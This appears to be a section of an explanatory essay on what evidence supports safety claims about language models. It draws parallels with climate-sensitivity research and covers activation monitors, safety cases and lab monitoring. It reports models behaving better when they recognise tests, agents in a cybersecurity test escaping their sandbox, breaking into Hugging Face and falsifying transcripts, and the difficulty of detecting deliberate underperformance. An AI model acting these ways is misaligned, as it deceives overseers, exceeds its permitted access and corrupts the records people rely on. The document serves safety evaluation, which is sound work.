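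*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) examines why combining the two parts of the activations gives biased answers. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and a few activations in language models are far larger than a bell curve would predict. In the paper's experiments, the method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's alternative approaches the rare output in stages. For example, it could keep the tenth of the activations that come closest to producing the output, generate new ones similar to those, and keep the closest tenth again. Six such stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

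The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A developer making a safety claim would usually prefer an estimate that is too high, but a method that overestimates on average can still give too low an estimate for the behaviour that matters. The staged method also depends on a fitted model of which activations are normal, so it could miss a trigger that produces activations unlike any in the fitted data.

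### Proofs, estimates and sampled tests

These methods apply to systems of very different sizes, and their results mean different things.

| | What a good result covers | What could make it misleading | Largest systems so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input in a defined set | The set or the definition of harm leaves something out | Whole network: one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Single layers near chosen sentences: language models with over a billion weights |
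| Average-case estimate | The average over a defined distribution of inputs | Parts treated as unrelated work together | Random networks 256 units wide, with clear gains over sampling at four hidden layers. Trained networks: single-token outputs of four-layer transformers |
| Sampled test | The average over inputs like those tested, with a stated confidence | Users' inputs differ from the tests | Any network that a developer can run, including the largest chatbots |

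The accuracy guarantee for random networks is an average over many sets of weights, so the estimate for one particular network can be further off. A sampled test doesn't assume random weights, which is a considerable advantage when testing a trained chatbot. But it requires many runs, because the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is still about 3/n.

Proofs and estimates both need a formal definition of the behaviour, which is a problem for claims about lying. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model can supply one. A developer could define a lie as any answer that a particular model, given fixed instructions, labels as a lie. This definition is exact, so in principle the developer could prove or estimate how often the chatbot's answers meet it. But the analysis would have to cover both networks, and the result would still miss any lie that the second model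 failed to label as one.

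## Deciding which safety claim the evidence supports

By this stage, a developer usually has several pieces of inconclusive evidence and must decide how strong a claim they support together. For example, sampled tests may have found no lies, a "deception" pattern may have stayed inactive, and a search may have found most of the behaviours that colleagues planted. Climate scientists faced a similar decision about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They reached a useful answer even though no single model or record could settle the question.

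### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

In 1979 a US panel estimated that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range, giving a 66% chance that the value is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7 °C.

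The estimate of climate sensitivity combined three lines of evidence. Process evidence comes from measurements and detailed simulations of individual feedbacks, such as the change in low cloud when the sea warms. The historical record covers warming since the 19th century, and the palaeoclimate record covers much older changes, including the last ice age. A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three. The best evidence against a value above 4.5 °C is how much the planet cooled during the last ice age.

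Sherwood and colleagues did not use the range of sensitivities in climate models as their own estimate. The models do not capture all of scientists' knowledge or uncertainty about feedbacks. They are also not fully independent of the historical record, since some groups tune their models to past warming, so using both as evidence could count the same observations twice.

The models were still useful for working out what each record should look like for a given sensitivity. They showed, for example, that the planet could have warmed fairly little in the 20th century even if the sensitivity was high. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledged the risk that an error common to the models could affect all three lines of evidence.

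The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021 and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. For the first time, it did not count the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence.

To find out how much the answer depended on each kind of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues repeated the calculation without it.

| Evidence left out | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
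| Process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Palaeoclimate record | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

The lower limit hardly depends on any one line of evidence, but the upper limit depends heavily on evidence from the distant past. The main calculation starts by assuming that all strengths of each feedback are equally likely. Assuming instead that all values of the sensitivity are equally likely raises the 66% range to 2.8–4.5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues therefore also reported a wider range, 2.3–4.5 °C, to cover the alternatives they considered plausible.

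Some earlier studies had seemed to disagree only because they measured different things, so researchers first had to settle on one definition of sensitivity. A developer has the same problem if the tests count lies per conversation, a monitor counts suspicious tokens and customers send in complaints. The developer can't combine these figures before working out what each implies about the rate named in the safety claim.

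### Testing one mechanism

Climate scientists have also made progress by testing particular reasons for expecting a high sensitivity. One reason involved trade-wind cumulus, the small clouds that cover much of the subtropical ocean and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In some models with a high sensitivity, these clouds shrink a lot as the climate warms. The proposed explanation was that warming strengthens vertical mixing, which carries moisture up from the base of the clouds and brings drier air down, so the clouds evaporate. If so, there should be less cloud when mixing is stronger.

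Scientists tested this near Barbados in January and February 2020, in a field campaign called EUREC4A. One aircraft flew in circles 220 km across and dropped more than 800 instruments through the air below. Another flew near the base of the clouds and measured them with radar and lidar, which uses laser light. The first set of measurements let the scientists estimate the mixing from a simple balance:

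$$M = E + W$$

M is the rate at which air leaves the layer below the clouds and rises into them. E is the rate at which drier air enters that layer from above. W is the average vertical velocity of the air across the circle, which is negative when the air sinks. The campaign averages were 18.3 millimetres per second for E, −0.9 for W and 17.4 for M.

These averages fit the proposed explanation well, because drier air from above replaced nearly all the air that rose into the clouds. The day-to-day variation did not fit. W varied about as much as E, and the air was moister when W was high and drier when E was high. These effects cancelled, so the correlation between mixing and humidity was only −0.08. The correlation between mixing and cloud was +0.72, but the explanation required a negative one.

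Ten climate models did badly on the same comparison. Only one had a strong positive link between mixing and cloud, and its link between humidity and cloud was unrealistic. The models greatly underestimated the variation in W, because much of it comes from motions smaller than a grid cell. In most of them, cloud also depended too much on humidity. In the four models where trade-wind clouds amplified warming the most, the link between mixing and cloud was negative or very weak. The later study *Cloud transition across the daily cycle illuminates model responses of trade cumuli* (2023) similarly reports that models with a realistic daily cycle in these clouds tend to predict only a weak feedback.

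The campaign removed one reason to expect a high sensitivity but did not rule it out. It lasted about a month in one region, and most of the increase in sensitivity in CMIP6 came from low clouds outside the tropics.

A developer can test a suspected mechanism in a network in the same way. If a chatbot behaves well only because it recognises tests, making it less able to recognise them should make it behave worse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case where this happened. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of them, an unexpected improvement, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

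Subtracting a single direction was enough to show that the 0% result was misleading. The experiment supports the claim that the model sometimes misbehaves when it is less aware of being tested. It does not show that the model misbehaves in 8% of real conversations, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have had other effects on the model, and the test scenarios were not a random sample of what users ask for.

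### Safety cases

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long used safety cases to set out such reasoning. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect them. For the chatbot, the main claim might be that it lies in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. The smaller claims could include that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the people who read them can recognise a lie, and that the chatbot does not behave differently when tested. A reader who doubts the main claim can see which part to challenge.

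AI companies have begun to write documents of this kind. In an early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025. They estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

Interpretability has so far played a supporting role in safety arguments. In a later report, Anthropic argued that its model could not have undermined the company's alignment assessment, and gave exploratory interpretability work as one of several reasons. The others included tests of the model's ability to sabotage work, checks on whether its written reasoning was faithful, and exercises with models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. If the interpretability work turned out to be wrong, the argument would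 be weaker, but the other evidence would still support it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it:

- experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely;
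- experience with training processes designed to cause problems suggests that it is somewhat unlikely;
- it is somewhat unlikely that the training these models received produced it;
- it is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

Here, four moderately strong arguments together support a strong conclusion, much as three lines of evidence narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. They do so only to the extent that they can fail independently. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends partly on earlier assessments. If the old and new assessments miss the same problems, the first and fourth arguments are both weaker. Anthropic lists related limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

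*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the argument, adds two caveats to another of the eight claims, that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The first is that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. The second is that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving one of its models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

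Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raises the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer can make such revisions more credible by writing down in advance which findings would weaken its safety case, and by how much.

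Outside reviewers can also find weak points, but how many they find depends on what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR. They used only the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact passages, but made no redactions. Reviewers with this much access can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but to check a claim about a network's activations, they would need the activations or the network.

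### What an alarm shows and what silence shows

A monitor that watches a network's activations can support some claims much better than others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new network has a hidden tendency to deceive, and runs a monitor on a standard set of conversations. The monitor raises an alarm for 60% of deceptive networks and 1% of honest ones. After an alarm, the chance that the network is deceptive is

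$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 87\%$$

If the monitor stays silent, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 4\%$$

An alarm from the monitor multiplies the odds of deception by 60, while the absence of an alarm divides them by only about 2.5. An alarm can therefore justify stopping a release, even though the absence of one is a poor reason to approve it.

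The 4% figure assumes that neither training nor selection favoured deceptive networks that the monitor misses. If the developer penalised alarms during training, or trained several networks and chose one that raised no alarm, the monitor may catch a much smaller share of the deceptive networks that remain. If it catches 10% of them, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 9%.

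Running the monitor again may not help either. Suppose the developer uses ten different sets of conversations and the monitor is silent on all of them. If it had an independent 60% chance of catching a deceptive network each time, the chance of deception would be about 1 in 78,000. But the monitor may always catch the same 60% of deceptive networks and always miss the other 40%, in which case the chance stays between 4 and 5%, however many sets the developer tries. The developer can test which is closer to the truth by planting known deceptive behaviours in several networks and checking whether the monitor keeps missing the same ones.

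The chance that an alarm indicates deception also depends on conditions. If the network writes a lot of fiction and the monitor's false-alarm rate rises to 10%, that chance is only 40%. Overestimating it is easier to correct than trusting the monitor's silence too much, because the developer can read the conversations that set off the alarm, while silence doesn't direct them to any particular conversation.

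False alarms become a bigger problem when lies are rare. In a million conversations with 100 lies, the same error rates would produce 60 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A second, slower check could examine only the conversations that raised alarms. If it recognised 90% of the lies and wrongly passed on 1% of the rest, people would have to read about 154 conversations, 54 of them containing lies. But the two checks together would miss 46 of the 100 lies, and no later check limited to the conversations they passed on could recover them. The developer would have to read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm to estimate how many lies were getting through.

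### Combining evidence about one network

Sherwood and colleagues' method of leaving out one line of evidence at a time is easy to copy. Suppose the developer starts with the same 10% chance of deception and has three reassuring results. The behavioural tests multiply the odds of honesty by 5, the silent monitor by 2.5, and a review of the training data by 2. If the three results are independent, the developer can multiply these factors together.

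| Evidence used | Chance that the network is deceptive |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.4% |
| All except the tests of behaviour | 2.2% |
| All except the monitor | 1.1% |
| All except the training review | 0.9% |

The numbers are invented, and in practice the factors would be rough judgements. But the calculation shows that this case depends mainly on the behavioural tests, so the developer should put most effort into checking them.

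All these figures could be too low if the lines of evidence are not independent. A network that recognised the test conversations might behave well in them and also trigger no detection by the monitor, which read activations from the same conversations. If both results were uninformative for this reason, only the training review would count as evidence, and the chance of deception would be about 5%.

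Sherwood and colleagues also used a less formal method. They described what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very high or very low despite all the evidence, so that readers could judge how plausible each story was. For a deceptive chatbot, one story might require it to lie only in Turkish, and both the monitor and the people who read Turkish conversations to miss the lies. Another might require only that the chatbot recognise tests. The second story requires fewer coincidences, so it deserves more attention even if the first is easier to investigate.

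### Monitors at the laboratories

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, has been more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

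The team also expects to need these monitors more. Developers can currently detect many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

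AI systems can also tamper with their own written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated. OpenAI said that its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running then. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of the model's activations. The incident therefore provides no evidence about how well a monitor of activations would have done.

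OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company now uses, which starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a response by people. Probes suit the first stage because they compute little more than a weighted sum of activations the network has already produced. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

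Nobody yet knows how far developers can rely on monitoring systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and says their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's. Nanda and colleagues recommend judging interpretability research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards safety. One example is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

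Their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) persuaded them that this was necessary. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but could not tell how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, they expected a probe built from a few SAE features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. SAEs were still useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for.

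Nanda and colleagues argue that partial understanding of networks has already produced useful results. They do not call for an end to more ambitious research, and they accept that near-complete explanations might become possible with more time and investment.

Critics worry about what such a standard leaves out. One reader of the proposal said that people often make important discoveries out of curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers compare interpretability methods, which take extra work, with simpler methods that never look inside the network. The projects that survive are those that score well, which may not be those that explain the most.

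The evidence a safety claim needs depends on how far the claim reaches beyond the tests. A developer who has measured a monitor's error rates on conversations like those it will see can use it without knowing why it works. To extend the claim to very different conversations, the developer needs reason to think the same mechanism will still operate, and a score on a proxy task doesn't provide that. The scientists who studied clouds near Barbados focused on the one mechanism that a disputed prediction depended on, rather than trying to explain every droplet or grading models only by how well they matched average cloud cover. Interpretability researchers could do the same for whichever mechanism matters most to a safety case.

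### The case for top-down accounts

Some researchers think interpretability should start from large-scale patterns rather than individual neurons and circuits. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living body, and that scientists understand such systems mainly through their higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the air. It also seems unlikely that a paragraph could explain a network with a terabyte of weights, because someone could then presumably build a far smaller network that did the same job.

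The essay recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. The refusal direction is one such pattern. As further support, AI Frontiers points out that networks often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the whole network may be more informative than any single part.

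The comparison with meteorology supports only part of this argument. The differences between air molecules average out almost at once, so meteorologists can describe the air by its temperature and pressure, but the clouds in a grid cell are often too few and too varied to average out. How well a top-down account of a network works depends on whether the details it leaves out average out, which researchers have to test for each behaviour.

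The AI Frontiers essay acknowledges a related problem. Compressing a network into a few core features loses the unusual cases where simple rules fail, and these are often the dangerous ones. The essay presents this as an objection to explaining networks through their mechanisms, but it applies equally to descriptions of large-scale patterns, because both leave out most of the network.

Another argument for coarse accounts is that they can reliably answer limited questions even about systems whose exact behavior can only be found by running them. An ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Similarly, a coarse description of a chatbot might predict that a round of training will make it flatter users more often, but not which user it will mislead tomorrow.

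If this is right, it limits detailed explanations as well as coarse ones and makes direct testing more important. Running a network is easy, so a description has to offer something that running the network does not. It might help researchers find a rare behaviour sooner, detect a network that behaves differently in tests, or predict the effects of a change before making it. There is a good case that top-down accounts help predict the effects of changes, and a weaker case that they help find rare behaviours.

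### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The table gives the minimum for each kind of claim. A developer who cannot meet it should make a weaker claim from higher in the table or, for the last two rows, limit the claim to fewer conditions.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network can lie | One example, found by any method and confirmed by running the full network |
| A pattern is a useful warning of lying | Its catch rate and false-alarm rate on new conversations like those it will monitor |
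| A pattern influences lying | Interventions that change how often the network lies, while similar changes to other patterns do not |
| The network lies in less than 5% of conversations of a stated kind | A direct count in a random sample of those conversations, by people or a method with known error rates |
| The network lies in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 | About 30,000 independent, realistic conversations with no lies, and evidence that it does not behave differently when tested |
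| The network probably has no hidden tendency to deceive | Several lines of evidence that could not all fail for the same reason, including a search that found behaviours planted by a separate team |
| The same low rate of lying will hold for new kinds of user | Separate results for each important group, including deliberate attackers, and evidence that the discarded detail has little effect in those conditions |
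| The network never gives a forbidden output within a defined set of inputs | A check of every input, or a proof that covers them all and bounds the effect of whatever the description leaves out |
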